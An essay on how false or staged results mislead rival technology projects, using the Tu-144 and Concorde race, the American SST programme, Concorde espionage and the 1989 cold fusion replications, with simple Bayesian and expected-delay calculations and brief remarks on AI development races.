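# How misleading demonstrations and deliberate deception send technological followers into dead ends

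## What a follower learns from a leader, and how the lesson can be false

When several governments, companies or laboratories try to develop the same technology, the ones behind usually watch the one in front. The *leader* is the project that is ahead, or that its rivals believe to be ahead. A *follower* is a project that trails the leader and is guided by its results. This guidance can save years, because a follower that knows which design worked can skip the designs that failed, but it can also be wrong. A *misleading signal* is a result, demonstration, document or product that causes a follower to believe something false, whether or not anyone intended it.

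The Soviet supersonic airliner is a convenient but imperfect first case. Britain and France signed their agreement to build Concorde on November 29, 1962, according to EBSCO. *A Long Journey into the Sky*, from the Kazan university KAI, reports that the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered the Tupolev design bureau to build a rival, the Tu-144, on July 16, 1963. The government told Tupolev that Concorde had started earlier but that the Soviet aircraft should fly first, according to FlightGlobal. The Tu-144 first flew on December 31, 1968, two months before Concorde.

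The Soviet idea for a supersonic airliner did not come from Concorde. The US State Department's Office of the Historian, in its *Editorial Note*, dates the first Soviet design work to the late 1950s, and according to Klein (2016), in *The Cold War Race to Build the Concorde*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly ordered an airliner some months before the Anglo-French agreement. Concorde gave Soviet planners a rival to beat and a date to beat it by. In 1963 it could not yet give them *proof of feasibility*, which is evidence from someone else's success that a thing can be done, because no supersonic airliner had flown. They had only the weaker evidence that two governments with good engineers had decided to pay for one. A follower that waits for proof starts late, so it has a reason to act on weaker evidence.

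The Tu-144 flew, but Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, made only 55 passenger flights with it. KAI reprints the Tupolev company's own later conclusion that the Soviet Union had no natural market for such an aircraft. The project was therefore a *dead end*, meaning a line of work that cannot reach its goal or that reaches one not worth its cost. Concorde offered little guidance about the market. Klein notes that in 1967 its backers projected 200 aircraft, but the manufacturers built 20.

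The United States was a follower in the same race, but its advisers were more careful about what they took from the leader. Eugene Black and Stanley de J. Osborne, whom President Kennedy had appointed to study the finances, warned in December 1963 that compressing the American schedule to match Concorde's was technically and economically dangerous. They thought a better aircraft arriving two or three years after the first Concorde deliveries could still take most of the world market. They therefore rejected Concorde's timetable but still accepted its premise that a large market existed. The Americans stopped work in 1971, before finishing a prototype.

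### What a signal can get wrong

Black and Osborne's report shows why it helps to separate the things a follower learns from a leader. A signal can mislead a follower about whether a technology is possible, which route leads to it, or whether it is worth having. A follower can learn little about the others from a signal that is accurate about one. In June 1969, according to KAI, the Tu-144 became the first airliner to break the sound barrier, which proved that an airliner could fly at supersonic speed but left open whether enough people would pay to fly in it.

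Cold fusion, the 1989 report from chemists in Utah that nuclear fusion could take place in a tabletop cell near room temperature, was an error about possibility. The natural check on such an error is *replication*, an independent attempt to obtain the reported result again, though a laboratory that fails to replicate can always suspect its own technique. With an error about the route, the goal may be reachable, but not by the design the follower has copied. Working computer chips and gas turbines exist, for example, but a follower may discover that the particular one it copied is flawed only when it breaks in service. Errors about worth tend to surface last, since a follower can build the whole product correctly before customers decline to buy it.

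Signals also mislead for different reasons. The leader may simply be mistaken. It may have rushed or staged a demonstration to please a government, investors or the press, and a rival may believe it without being the intended audience. Or the leader may set out to deceive the rival. Gus Weiss, an official on the staff of the US National Security Council, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that in January 1982 he proposed such a deception to the director of the CIA. American intelligence would supply Soviet technology spies with the products on their shopping list, altered to look genuine on arrival and fail later. A defect deliberately put into something that a rival is expected to take is a *planted flaw*.

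Crossing what the follower gets wrong with the reason the signal was false gives a grid for the main cases.

| What the follower gets wrong | Honest mistake | Rushed or staged for show | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is possible | Cold fusion | – | Tests staged for a rival to watch |
| Which route leads to it | AI results that did not hold up in other laboratories | – | The Farewell Dossier; false material planted for those who copy AI models |
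| Whether it is worth having | Concorde, as a guide for the Tu-144 | The Tu-144's own hurried first flight | – |

The boundaries between the categories are approximate. The Utah chemists seem to have believed their result, but they announced it at a press conference before other scientists could read the paper, so haste was also a factor. Concorde also fits its cell only loosely. The Tupolev company attributes the Tu-144 largely to national prestige, so a better forecast of Concorde's sales might not have stopped the project. A dash means only that no main case fits best in that cell.

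The grid leaves out silence, which also wastes a good deal of followers' time. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, the economists Akcigit and Liu (2013) model two firms that can work on a risky line of research, which may turn out to be worthless, or on a safe line that pays less. Each firm sees its rival's successes, because the rival patents or publishes them, but not its failures. A firm that discovers the risky line is worthless therefore moves quietly to the safe one and lets its competitor keep working on the risky one. The opposite waste also occurs in the model, when a firm that has found nothing and seen no patent from its rival abandons a risky line that was in fact good. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) similarly argues that a company that cannot see a competitor's silent exit ends up either leaving late or winning a race for a project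 that was bound to fail.

Secrecy can easily become misdirection. Akcigit and Liu retell the story of the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years and published one of his old papers every six months so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing. The papers were genuine but gave a false impression of his current work. Anyone measuring the effect of a deception needs to compare it with the effect of silence. If a rival would have spent a year on a worthless line of research anyway because nobody warned it, a false result that keeps it there for the same year causes no extra delay.

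### How far one announcement should move a follower

Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, give a precise account of how a follower's belief ought to change. Two firms work on a first stage that may or may not be solvable. Each pays a running cost, and each can quit. Let α be the probability they both start with that the stage is solvable, and H the rate at which a firm succeeds if it is. In the early period of the race, when a firm would disclose a success at once, hearing nothing for a time *t* should bring the belief down to

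belief = α·e^(−2Ht) / (α·e^(−2Ht) + 1 − α).

The 2 is there because two firms have failed. Suppose the starting belief is 50% and H is 0.1 a month. After six months without success, a firm that looked only at its own failures would lower its belief to about 35%. If it also counted its rival's silence, its belief would fall to about 23%, so much of what it knows comes from the other firm.

A disclosed success has the opposite effect and raises the belief to 100%. In an earlier model by the economist Jay Pil Choi, every early success was good news for the rival because it showed that the problem was easier than feared. Song and Zhao object that firms can hide their successes, and that late in the race they will. But a firm in their model cannot fake a success. That assumption is reasonable when disclosure gives the follower a working solution, but much less so when the follower gets only an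 announcement, a demonstration or a stolen blueprint.

A firm can gain a lot by learning from a rival's signal when the signal is true. Awaya and Krishna (2019) study a race between a startup and an established firm that knows more about whether the innovation is feasible. In one equilibrium the startup wins more often, because the better-informed firm has less reason to learn from its rival.

Now let the signal be fallible. A follower thinks a certain route has a 10% chance of working. If it works, the leader will announce success with probability 0.8. If it does not, the leader will announce success anyway with probability 0.1, through error, haste or deceit. The leader announces success. By Bayes' rule, the follower's new belief is

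(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%.

Of a hundred such routes, ten work, and the leader announces eight of them. The leader also announces nine of the ninety that do not work. The follower therefore hears seventeen announcements, of which eight are true. If the leader had stayed quiet about a route, the follower's belief that it works would have fallen from 10% to about 2%.

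So the announcement has raised the follower's belief that the route works from 10% to 47%, but the claim is still more likely false than true. Whether the follower should act on it depends on the stakes. In Song and Zhao's model, firms start work only if the belief, multiplied by the success rate and the prize, exceeds the cost of the work. Similarly, suppose that trying the route costs $1 million and a working route is worth $5 million. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%. The follower therefore leaves the route alone at 10% and reasonably tries it at 47%, even though it will more often than not find nothing.

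The result depends most on the assumed rate of false announcements, 0.1. If the rate were 0.01, the same announcement would raise the belief to about 90%. A follower that knew the leader to be a liar would set the rate above 0.1 and raise its belief less. The calculation also covers only one question at a time. A follower needs the thing to be possible, the route to be right and the result to be worth the money, so it should check which of these beliefs each announcement bears on.

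### Counting the time lost

A rough rule turns belief into delay:

expected time lost = chance of being believed × share of effort diverted × time until the error is found.

If a follower has a 60% chance of believing a false result, and would then spend half its effort on it for the ten months it takes to find the error, its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 months of work. The 60% is the chance that the follower accepts the signal and acts on it, whereas the 47% above was how strongly it believed in the route. Three months is an average, since the follower loses five months if it believes the result and none if it doesn't.

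The three factors multiply, so a low value for any one of them keeps the expected loss small. If the follower can test the claim in one month instead of ten, the expected loss falls to about nine days. The rule assumes that diverted effort produces nothing and that progress on the main line is proportional to the effort left on it. Neither assumption is quite true. The project may stop altogether if the diverted half of the team includes the few engineers everyone else is waiting for, but the loss is small if the team had too little to do.

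The rule leaves out some losses. A team that has chased a false result for a year may lose its morale or its sponsor, and a funder who feels cheated may drop the whole field. Other projects can suffer too, as when the Tu-144's designers drew more than 1,000 specialists from other Soviet aviation programs, according to FlightGlobal. The rule also leaves out what happens after the follower discovers a deception. Weiss argued that his plan could not lose, because if the Soviets learned of it, they would come to distrust everything their spies had collected, including the sound material.

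Wasted work also has useful by-products. NASA used a modified Tu-144 as a flying laboratory for supersonic research in the 1990s, though this benefit came late and went partly to the United States. Failed research also trains the people who do it. Nick Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that firms do original research partly to build the skill they need to keep up with the state of the art, and some of that skill remains after a project fails. The by-products of a long diversion could make up for a fair part of the time lost, in which case the rule would overstate the damage.

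Delays of this kind matter for AI because arguments about whether one developer could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals, often assume that followers gain from the leader's results. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a leader can pull ahead by hoarding its innovations, as long as too many of them don't reach rivals through leaks, spies and the copying of its products. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* adds that public discoveries shorten the leader's *lead time*, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. Both versions assume that whatever reaches the follower is true. If enough of it were false, the leaks and copying would slow the follower down.

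## A leader's commercial mistake copied at speed: the Tu-144

The Tu-144 could fly but was not worth its cost, and the rush to fly it before Concorde also caused technical faults.

### From the Concorde agreement to the last passenger flight

Accounts differ on when Concorde became the target. *Soviet SST*, a Publishers Weekly review of Howard Moon's 1989 history of the Tu-144, dates Khrushchev's order to surpass the Anglo-French effort to 1961. The New World's *The rise and fall of Concordski* says he made the demand when he learned of the plans to build Concorde. Both may be true, since studies for Concorde had begun in 1954 and Khrushchev could have reacted to them well before Britain and France signed their agreement. A Soviet air-transport magazine published the Tu-144 concept in January 1962, ten months before that agreement.

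Under the timetable that came with the Soviet decree of July 1963, the aviation ministry planned to build five flying prototypes in four years, with the first ready in 1966. The Tupolev bureau missed that date. Accounts of the decree also give 1968 as the year for the first flight. The prototype took off on the last day of that year and, according to Klein, flew for 38 minutes. Concorde's builders had planned to fly in February 1968 but postponed several times to fix problems and test components more thoroughly.

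| Milestone | Concorde | Tu-144 |
|---|---|---|
| Government commitment | November 1962 | July 1963 |
| First flight | March 1969 | December 1968 |
| First flight at twice the speed of sound | November 1970 | May 1970 |
| Start of passenger service | January 1976 | November 1977 |
| End of passenger service | October 2003 | June 1978 |

By the end of 1970, supersonic airliners were clearly feasible. Good evidence about their commercial value came in early 1973, when American and British government agencies forecast that they would cost substantially more per seat to operate than ordinary jets for the foreseeable future. A British government report predicted that the Tu-144 would cost even more per seat than Concorde. The Soviet government nevertheless opened passenger service four years later and did not cancel the programme until July 1983.

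This delay matters for the rule that measures lost time by how long a follower takes to find an error. Soviet officials could read the Western forecasts in 1973, but the work continued because its sponsors still wanted it. Some of them looked for another use for the aircraft. Vasily Reshetnikov, who commanded the Soviet long-range bomber force, recalled that Tupolev offered him a military version in 1972. Dmitry Ustinov, a powerful patron of the defence industries, later pressed the air force and the navy to take it for reconnaissance or jamming enemy radar. Reshetnikov and the commander of naval aviation both refused. After the cancellation, the government kept some aircraft as flying laboratories and used others to train pilots for the Soviet space shuttle.

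### What the deadline cost in engineering

The engine shows most clearly how the timetable shaped the aircraft. A jet engine's specific fuel consumption is the kilograms of fuel it burns per hour for each kilogram of thrust. Earlier Soviet design studies had found that a supersonic airliner needed a figure of no more than 1.2 in cruise. The only suitable engine that would be ready in time, the Kuznetsov NK-144, consumed fuel at a rate of 1.58, almost a third more. It had to run its afterburner, which injects extra fuel into the hot exhaust, throughout supersonic cruise. Concorde's engines could hold cruising speed without afterburners.

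With the NK-144 the Tu-144 had a range of about 2,500 km, against 6,470 km for Concorde. A standard formula for an aircraft in steady cruise shows how much of the gap came from fuel consumption:

range = (speed ÷ consumption) × (lift ÷ drag) × ln(weight at start ÷ weight at end).

Other things being equal, range is inversely proportional to fuel consumption. The later Tu-144D, whose Kolesov engines had a specific consumption of 1.22, could fly 5,330 km with a full load. With a consumption of 1.58, the same aircraft would fly about 4,100 km according to the formula. Higher consumption therefore explains much of the early shortfall, but not all of it. The rest presumably came from weight, aerodynamics and required fuel reserves, and the published ranges may also assume different loads. The 2,500 km figure cannot apply to every early aircraft, because the only Tu-144 passenger route, Aeroflot's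 service from Moscow to Alma-Ata, was about 3,100 km long.

Work on the Kolesov engine began in 1964, but its designers needed many years to make it economical and reliable. Without a deadline, the Tu-144 programme could have waited for it.

Soviet engineers tested a small version of the wing on a modified MiG-21 fighter, the MiG-21I, but it did not fly until 1968, too late to influence the prototype. Because of the test results, the bureau completely redesigned the wing for later aircraft. The prototype that flew before Concorde was therefore a demonstrator, and the airliner Aeroflot would use was a substantially different design still in development.

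The bureau also built the airframe from very large machined parts, some more than 19 metres long. This method looked advanced at the time, but cracks started from hidden defects in the metal, and the structure had no feature to stop them from spreading. In 1976 engineers at TsAGI, the central Soviet aerodynamics institute, loaded a production airframe until it failed. It cracked at 70% of the load it was supposed to withstand in flight, and the cracks ran for metres. This was eight years after the first flight and a year before passenger service began. The bureau eventually strengthened the airframe and changed the controls so that pilots could not overstress it.

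Aeroflot began carrying passengers on November 1, 1977, three days after the aircraft received its type certificate and in time for the sixtieth anniversary of the revolution. It flew the route once a week. Secondary accounts give 102 or 103 commercial flights, 55 with passengers and the rest with freight and mail. Later accounts cite Moon's history for a total of more than 226 failures in 181 hours of flying, roughly one every 48 minutes, with 80 of them in the air. Before each departure, the chief designer and two deputy ministers had to come to the airport and decide together whether the aircraft could go. On one flight in January 1978, according to the pilot Aleksandr Larin, more than twenty systems failed, and an alarm that the crew could not switch off sounded for 75 minutes until the navigator stuffed a passenger's pillow into the horn.

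On May 23, 1978, a new Tu-144D caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed, killing two of the crew. Aeroflot flew its last Tu-144 passengers nine days later.

The Tu-144's problems had causes besides the deadline. Moon and the metals specialist Iosif Fridlyander point out that by the early 1970s the Tupolev bureau was also developing other airliners and two bombers, and could not give the Tu-144 its full attention. Alexander Poukhov, one of the designers, thought the aircraft was ten or even fifteen years ahead of what the country could do. A few more years of testing would have caught the cracking before an aircraft flew in public, but would probably not have closed a gap of that size.

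### The American programme as a second follower

American officials had better evidence about the market than their Soviet counterparts but at first set it aside. *Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists' role in such decisions, recounts that President Kennedy's proposal for a supersonic transport, or SST, used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, although the institute had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program." Even the manufacturers bidding for the federal contract could make only a marginal case that the aircraft would compete with large subsonic jets.

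The American government went ahead because the aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the air force believed that supersonic travel was the inevitable next step. They also feared what Soviet or Anglo-French control of the market would do to American prestige and the balance of payments. The rivals' commitment therefore counted for more than a direct study of whether anyone needed the aircraft. The American and Soviet programmes each rested partly on fear of the others, so neither could add much to the evidence for demand, although an observer could easily have taken the three programmes for independent judgements that a market existed.

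Unlike the Tupolev bureau, which tried to be first, the Americans tried to build a better aircraft. Their Boeing 2707 was to carry 260 to 298 passengers and fly faster than Concorde, at a speed that required titanium instead of aluminium. In *The SST and the Good Earth*, a speech he gave as programme director, Magruder (1970) promised airlines an economic advantage of 21 to 27% over Concorde and entry into service in 1978.

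His speech also shows how a supporter could use the leader as an argument. Critics had said that a faster airliner would encourage Americans to travel and spend their dollars abroad. Magruder answered that a "viable Concorde" made this irrelevant, because people would fly supersonic whichever aircraft they used. He also warned that airlines like to buy a whole family of aircraft from one maker, so Concorde could help sell a European twin-engine airbus with 250 seats. He was right to worry about European airliners, but the airbus later took a large share of the market from American manufacturers without any help from Concorde.

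On March 17, 1971, Representative Brooks told the House that the public's investment in the programme would exceed $1 billion, and that supporters had promised to return all of the government's $1.3 billion through royalties (Congressional Record, 1971). He had read the contract and objected that the public would recover its money only if the aircraft met specific criteria, including titanium construction and a cruising speed of at least 2.2 times the speed of sound.

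The next day the House voted to end the funding, by 218 to 204 according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* and by 217 to 204 according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971). On March 24 the Senate rejected, by 51 votes to 46, an attempt to restore $134 million for two prototypes. The House then briefly reversed its position, and President Nixon, in a statement published by The American Presidency Project, congratulated it and urged the Senate to follow. The Senate did not, and by July the House was voting, 307 to 99, on the money to close the programme down.

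Congress stopped the SST, which would probably have lost money, but members' doubts about the market were only part of the reason. Noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere had become national issues, and Magruder gave more of his speech to them than to competition. Annual funding also gave the SST's opponents a chance to stop it every year, whereas in the Soviet Union the decision that the Tu-144 had failed was up to the same small group of officials who had ordered it.

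### What the first Soviet flight told the West

Newspapers around the world put the Tu-144's flight of December 1968 on their front pages, and Klein reports that the photographs shocked Concorde's designers. The prototype was a poor guide to how close the Soviet Union was to carrying passengers, so the flight could have misled Western governments into spending more or hurrying.

There is some evidence that the Tu-144's hurried flight misled observers about when the aircraft would enter service, but it may have added little to their error. Aviation Week (1969) reported in August that the Tu-144 could enter domestic service in 1972. It first carried freight at the end of 1975 and passengers in late 1977. Observers were about equally wrong about Concorde, whose makers staged no early flight. In a special report, the CIA (1967) expected Concorde to enter service in 1971, and it did so in 1976.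 Forecasters should apparently have expected a five-year delay for any supersonic airliner.

An effect on government decisions is harder to find. Washington already knew about the Tu-144, which the CIA had compared with Concorde and the American design 21 months before the flight. The agency's table put the Tu-144's orders at only 10 to 20, all for Aeroflot. Magruder, the director of the American programme, had as strong a motive as anyone to exaggerate the Soviet threat. Yet in July 1970, after the Tu-144 had flown at twice the speed of sound, he named Concorde as the economic competition and added the Soviet aircraft only "to a lesser degree perhaps."

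Supporters of the American programme did cite both Concorde and the Tu-144. According to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, they argued that a win would bring as many as 50,000 jobs, that a loss would send a fortune in airline spending overseas, and that the French, British and Soviet projects had already taken the lead. The Tu-144 thus gave them a talking point. But fear of Soviet competition had been part of the case for the programme since it began in 1963, years before the prototype flew, and Congress voted to stop the programme two years after the flight. Brooks's speech on the eve of the House vote dealt with the contract and the cost to the public. Any extra money the flight won for the American programme was not enough to save it.

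### Espionage and the rumour of planted data

The Western press called the Tu-144 "Concordski" because of its needle nose and triangular wing, and many people concluded that Soviet designers had copied stolen plans. Soviet agents certainly stole some. In February 1965 French counter-intelligence officers arrested Sergei Pavlov, who ran Aeroflot's Paris office, carrying drawings of Concorde's landing gear and anti-lock brakes, and France expelled him. In 1977 French police arrested Sergei Fabiev, who had worked with Soviet military intelligence since 1962. Decoded messages from Moscow had congratulated him on obtaining the complete plans of Concorde.

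The largest known theft was in Britain. Farber (2023), in *Professor Unmasks Russian Spy Who Stole the Secrets of Concorde*, reports that a spy codenamed Agent Ace handed over 90,000 pages in the 1970s, including designs for Concorde's Olympus 593 engines. The evidence comes from the archive of Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB officer who defected. Lawson, in *The Concorde spy who sold secrets to Russia*, dates Ace's recruitment to 1967, but most of this material must still have reached Moscow too late to shape the prototype. The engine drawings did not lead to a Soviet copy of the Olympus either, since the later Tu-144s used the Kolesov engine that Soviet designers had begun in 1964.

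At least one confession was unreliable. James Doyle, an electrician who had worked on Concorde near Bristol, said on television in 1971 that he had sold the Soviets details of the aircraft's system for warning pilots of faults. The British attorney general advised that a prosecution was unlikely to succeed on the evidence, and Lawson found no proof that Doyle had passed on anything.

The claim that the West planted false data among the stolen papers has much weaker support. In October 1981 the BBC programme *Newsnight* discussed Soviet interest in Concorde, and a former spy suggested that the Soviets might have received incorrect information that might have contributed to the Paris crash of 1973. This is one man's conjecture. To contribute to the crash, a planted drawing would have had to reach the right designers and pass their calculations and wind-tunnel tests, and the part built from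 it would have had to fail during that flight. None of the espionage cases above includes a false drawing, or testimony from an officer who prepared one.

The differences between the two aircraft count against the rumour as well. The Tu-144 was larger and faster than Concorde, and it began from Tupolev's own design for a bomber, the Tu-135. The prototype's wing resembled Concorde's in outline but lacked its conical curvature, and the production aircraft's wing had a different outline, developed with the help of the MiG-21I. The production aircraft also had two small retractable wings, called canards, behind the cockpit, which Concorde lacked. The Tu-144 cooled its cabin air with turbines, whereas Concorde used its fuel. The Tu-144's engine air intakes were twice as long as Concorde's. Jean Rech of Sud Aviation, Concorde's French builder, thought this was because Soviet engineers wrongly believed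 that a long intake was necessary to smooth the airflow. Good stolen data about Concorde's intakes could have corrected that mistake.

At the Paris Air Show on June 3, 1973, the Tu-144 climbed steeply at the end of its display, pitched down and broke up as the crew tried to recover. Six crew members and eight people on the ground died. French and Soviet investigators said that they could not determine the cause, and several explanations have competed since:

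- The pilot swerved to avoid a French Mirage jet that was photographing the canards. In the 1998 television documentary *Supersonic Spies*, whose transcript Bell (1999) reproduces in part, the French investigator Jean Forestier admits that nobody had warned the Soviet crew about the Mirage. The official statement found no real risk of collision but thought that the pilot might have been surprised.
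- A crew member carrying a film camera fell or dropped it during the manoeuvre and blocked the controls. The investigators considered this possibility but had no firm evidence for it.
- The crew were trying to outdo Concorde's display with a manoeuvre that they had not rehearsed, with an automatic system that would have limited the loads on the wing switched off.
- The structure was too weak. Fridlyander blamed defects in the alloy, and Vadim Razumikhin, who worked on the aircraft, wrote that it broke at less than its design load.

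These explanations can be combined, since a violent manoeuvre would have exposed a weak airframe. The official report cleared the design, but Moon argues that both governments had reasons to want that result, as France was seeking permission to fly Concorde over Soviet territory. Fridlyander's explanation has the best physical support, because the airframe that cracked at 70% of its design load in TsAGI's 1976 test was the same version as the one that crashed. It also leaves little need to blame a planted drawing. The outer left wing, which Soviet engineers had redesigned themselves, broke away first. A false figure elsewhere in the aircraft's design remains possible, but nobody has produced one.

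### Whether the Soviet Union had reasons of its own

Concorde's example may be less to blame for the Tu-144 than the race between them suggests, because a supersonic airliner plausibly suited the Soviet Union. Its eastern cities were thousands of kilometres from Moscow, the train journey could take a week, and sonic booms over Siberia would disturb few people with the power to object. Early estimates suggested that Aeroflot would need only 20 aircraft, so the programme did not depend on a large world market.

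Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to be confident. In *The Tu 144 story* (2017), the aviation journalist David Kaminski-Morrow argues that early success in space persuaded them that they could compete with prestigious Western projects. Tupolev had already surprised the West in the 1950s with a jet airliner, the Tu-104. The government had rushed that aircraft into service for prestige before its designers had solved serious stability problems, so this kind of haste predated Concorde.

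Prestige explains the decision to build the Tu-144 better than the need to fly long distances does. An airliner with a range of 2,500 km could not serve the long Siberian routes that were supposed to justify it. The production aircraft had a longer range, and Aeroflot had eight that were certified, but it flew passengers on only one route. In 1976, before the Tu-144 entered passenger service, the airline was already promoting the Il-86, a large subsonic jet from the rival Ilyushin bureau. Ilyushin had studied operating costs and surveyed Aeroflot's needs in advance. The Soviet Union therefore had sound evidence from one of its own design bureaus about what was worth building, and did not need to infer it from Concorde.

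The Soviet Union might well have built some version of the Tu-144 without Concorde, but later and after more testing. It would have been more reliable, but would still have cost far more per seat to fly than an Il-86.

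## A false result that many laboratories tried to repeat: cold fusion

The Tu-144 was a working aircraft that the Soviet Union had little use for. Cold fusion, which many laboratories tried to reproduce, would clearly be valuable as a cheap new source of energy, but there is still no good evidence that the reaction takes place.

### The claim and the missing recipe

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton announced they had achieved nuclear fusion in a glass jar at room temperature. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases millions of times more energy per reaction than any chemical process. But nuclei repel each other, and physicists normally need temperatures of millions of degrees to force them together. Pons and Fleischmann ran a current between a platinum wire and a palladium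 rod in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Palladium absorbs large amounts of hydrogen, and they believed the deuterium inside the rod was fusing. Their main evidence was *excess heat*, or more heat than the current could account for. According to Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, they reported more than 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium for over 120 hours.

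There were already reasons to doubt cold fusion. Deuterium nuclei are more than twice as far apart in palladium as they are in ordinary deuterium gas, which does not fuse. Two chemists in Berlin, Fritz Paneth and Kurt Peters, had also reported in 1926 that palladium turned hydrogen into helium, but they later acknowledged that the helium had come from the air.

The two chemists announced their result at a press conference partly because they had a competitor. Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was about to report a much weaker effect, a small number of neutrons without any heat. Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask* reports that the two teams agreed to post their papers to the journal *Nature* together on March 24. The University of Utah wanted to establish priority, with patents in mind, and called the press conference for the day before. Fleischmann later told Voss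 (1999), in *Whatever happened to cold fusion?*, that he had opposed any public announcement and that the university had insisted. When *Nature*'s editor asked for more details, the chemists said they were too busy and withdrew the paper. Another journal published their account on April 10.

Other laboratories therefore worked for eighteen days from news reports and faxed copies of a manuscript. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a team of nearly 40 people began each day by reviewing the rumours. Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989) describes how two young chemists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) bought a $60 bottle of heavy water the morning after the announcement. The newspapers had not said what else was in the liquid, so they guessed perchloric acid, and then lithium perchlorate. Both guesses were wrong. About a week later they received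 the manuscript, which listed the right ingredient, lithium deuteroxide, and they learned that their palladium wire was also too thin. On the night of April 19 the group went looking for a furnace after hearing a rumour that the palladium had to be cast, but Pons and Fleischmann had used ordinary extruded wire.

Because of the missing details, a team that found nothing could not tell whether cold fusion was false or whether it had used the wrong salt. This uncertainty did not trouble teams that found heat, even if their cells differed from the one in Utah.

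### From Texas to Baltimore

On Monday, April 10, Charles Martin, Bruce Gammon and Kenneth Marsh of Texas A&M University announced that a cell they had switched on early on Saturday morning was producing 60 to 80% more energy than they put in. The Los Angeles Times' *80% Energy Gain in Fusion Test Reported* (1989) quotes Martin calling the output "rock steady." The heat had appeared almost immediately, although Pons had said it took many days. Martin suggested that a smaller electrode probably needed less time. Because his result agreed with Utah's on the heat, he had an obvious reason to explain away the difference in timing.

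The group found less heat in later experiments, as Time's *Fusion Illusion* reported, and withdrew its result on June 19. In *Cold Fusion* (2003), a chemist who worked in Martin's laboratory that spring attributes the excess heat and explosions seen in such cells to chemical reactions. Deuterium escaping from the palladium can recombine with oxygen on the metal's surface and release heat. This reaction may not have produced the group's original result of 60 to 80%, and nobody seems to have published a specific cause for that result.

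Hours after the Texas announcement, James Mahaffey's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology said it had detected neutrons, which would be much stronger evidence of fusion than heat. The team withdrew the claim on April 13, after discovering that its neutron detector gave false readings when it warmed up. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California had already had the same problem. Its neutron count had risen near some warm electronic equipment and returned to normal when somebody brought in a fan. The Los Angeles Times reported this in the same article as Georgia Tech's announcement. Livermore had not announced its false alarm, so Georgia Tech had little chance to learn from it in time.

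Robert Huggins's group at Stanford University made a more careful comparison. It ran matching cells with heavy and ordinary water, and found 10 to 30% excess heat only in heavy water. However, Walter Meyerhof, also at Stanford, calculated that there should have been no excess and partly blamed a failure to stir the liquid, according to the American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989). An unstirred cell has warm and cool spots, so the reading depends on where the thermometer sits.

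Ordinary water is also an imperfect control, because the solution in heavy water conducts electricity only about half as well. In laboratories that held the voltage constant, the two cells carried different currents, which could create an apparent excess in the heavy-water cell. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the report of the US Department of Energy's panel on cold fusion, describes this and other faults.

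Its list shows how competent chemists could measure heat that was not there. Part of the electrical energy splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, and leaves an open cell with the gas. Experimenters corrected for this loss:

excess heat = measured heat − (cell voltage − 1.53) × current.

The 1.53 volts is the energy that leaves with the gas. A cell running at 5 volts and 1 amp draws 5 watts, of which 1.53 watts should escape. If a fifth of the gas recombines inside the cell, it releases about 0.3 watts, and the formula gives an excess of 6% although nothing unusual has happened. If all of it recombines, the apparent excess is 31%. The published replications that found heat reported an excess of between 2 and 30%, mostly less than the correction. Many groups measured the escaping gas to rule out this error, so it cannot explain every case. Still, most groups that used closed cells, which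 recombine all the gas on purpose and need no correction, found no excess.

Calibration was another weak point. Experimenters usually inferred heat from how much warmer the cell was than a surrounding water bath. To calibrate the cell, they switched on a small heater, measured the temperature rise, and assumed that each watt had the same effect at every temperature. But a hot cell sheds extra heat more readily than a cool one, so this method tends to overstate the cell's output. The panel thought that an error of a few percent here would invalidate nearly all the reports of excess heat. The excess was typically only about half a degree, or 20 millionths of a volt at the sensor.

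Caltech's effort grew to about 20 people under the chemist Nathan Lewis, and they spent much of their time finding false signals in their own experiments. The luminous dial of a chemist's watch set off a Geiger counter, a faulty connector caused a "burst of neutrons", and a dying battery in a temperature sensor made a cell seem to heat up. One full-sized cell ran for more than 450 hours without producing any neutrons or gamma rays. The group also copied the Utah cell from newspaper photographs, using Pons's finger for scale, and added holes for several thermometers. Pons and Fleischmann had relied on gas bubbles to stir the liquid, but Caltech found that the temperature varied from place to place despite vigorous bubbling.

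Lewis also worked backwards from the Utah paper and concluded that its largest heat outputs were calculated rather than measured. To get more than twice the break-even output, the chemists had assumed that a cell could run at 0.5 volts, which Lewis thought was about six times too low.

Caltech had planned to publish in a journal before speaking in public, but changed its mind after April 26, when the University of Utah's president asked Congress for at least $25 million towards a research centre. On May 1 Lewis presented the results to a special session of the American Physical Society in Baltimore, where the Caltech theorist Steven Koonin blamed the Utah claim on "incompetence and perhaps delusion." The society spread about 40 talks over two evenings, and most of the speakers had found nothing. A week later, at a meeting of electrochemists in Los Angeles, Pons and Fleischmann said that they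 no longer had confidence in their neutron measurements, but they stood by their heat measurements.

### How many confirmations a false claim attracts

A *false positive* is a test result that indicates an effect where there is none. Suppose cold fusion does not occur, 60 laboratories test for it, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, 60 × 0.05 = 3 laboratories will report success. The chance that none does is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance of at least one apparent confirmation.

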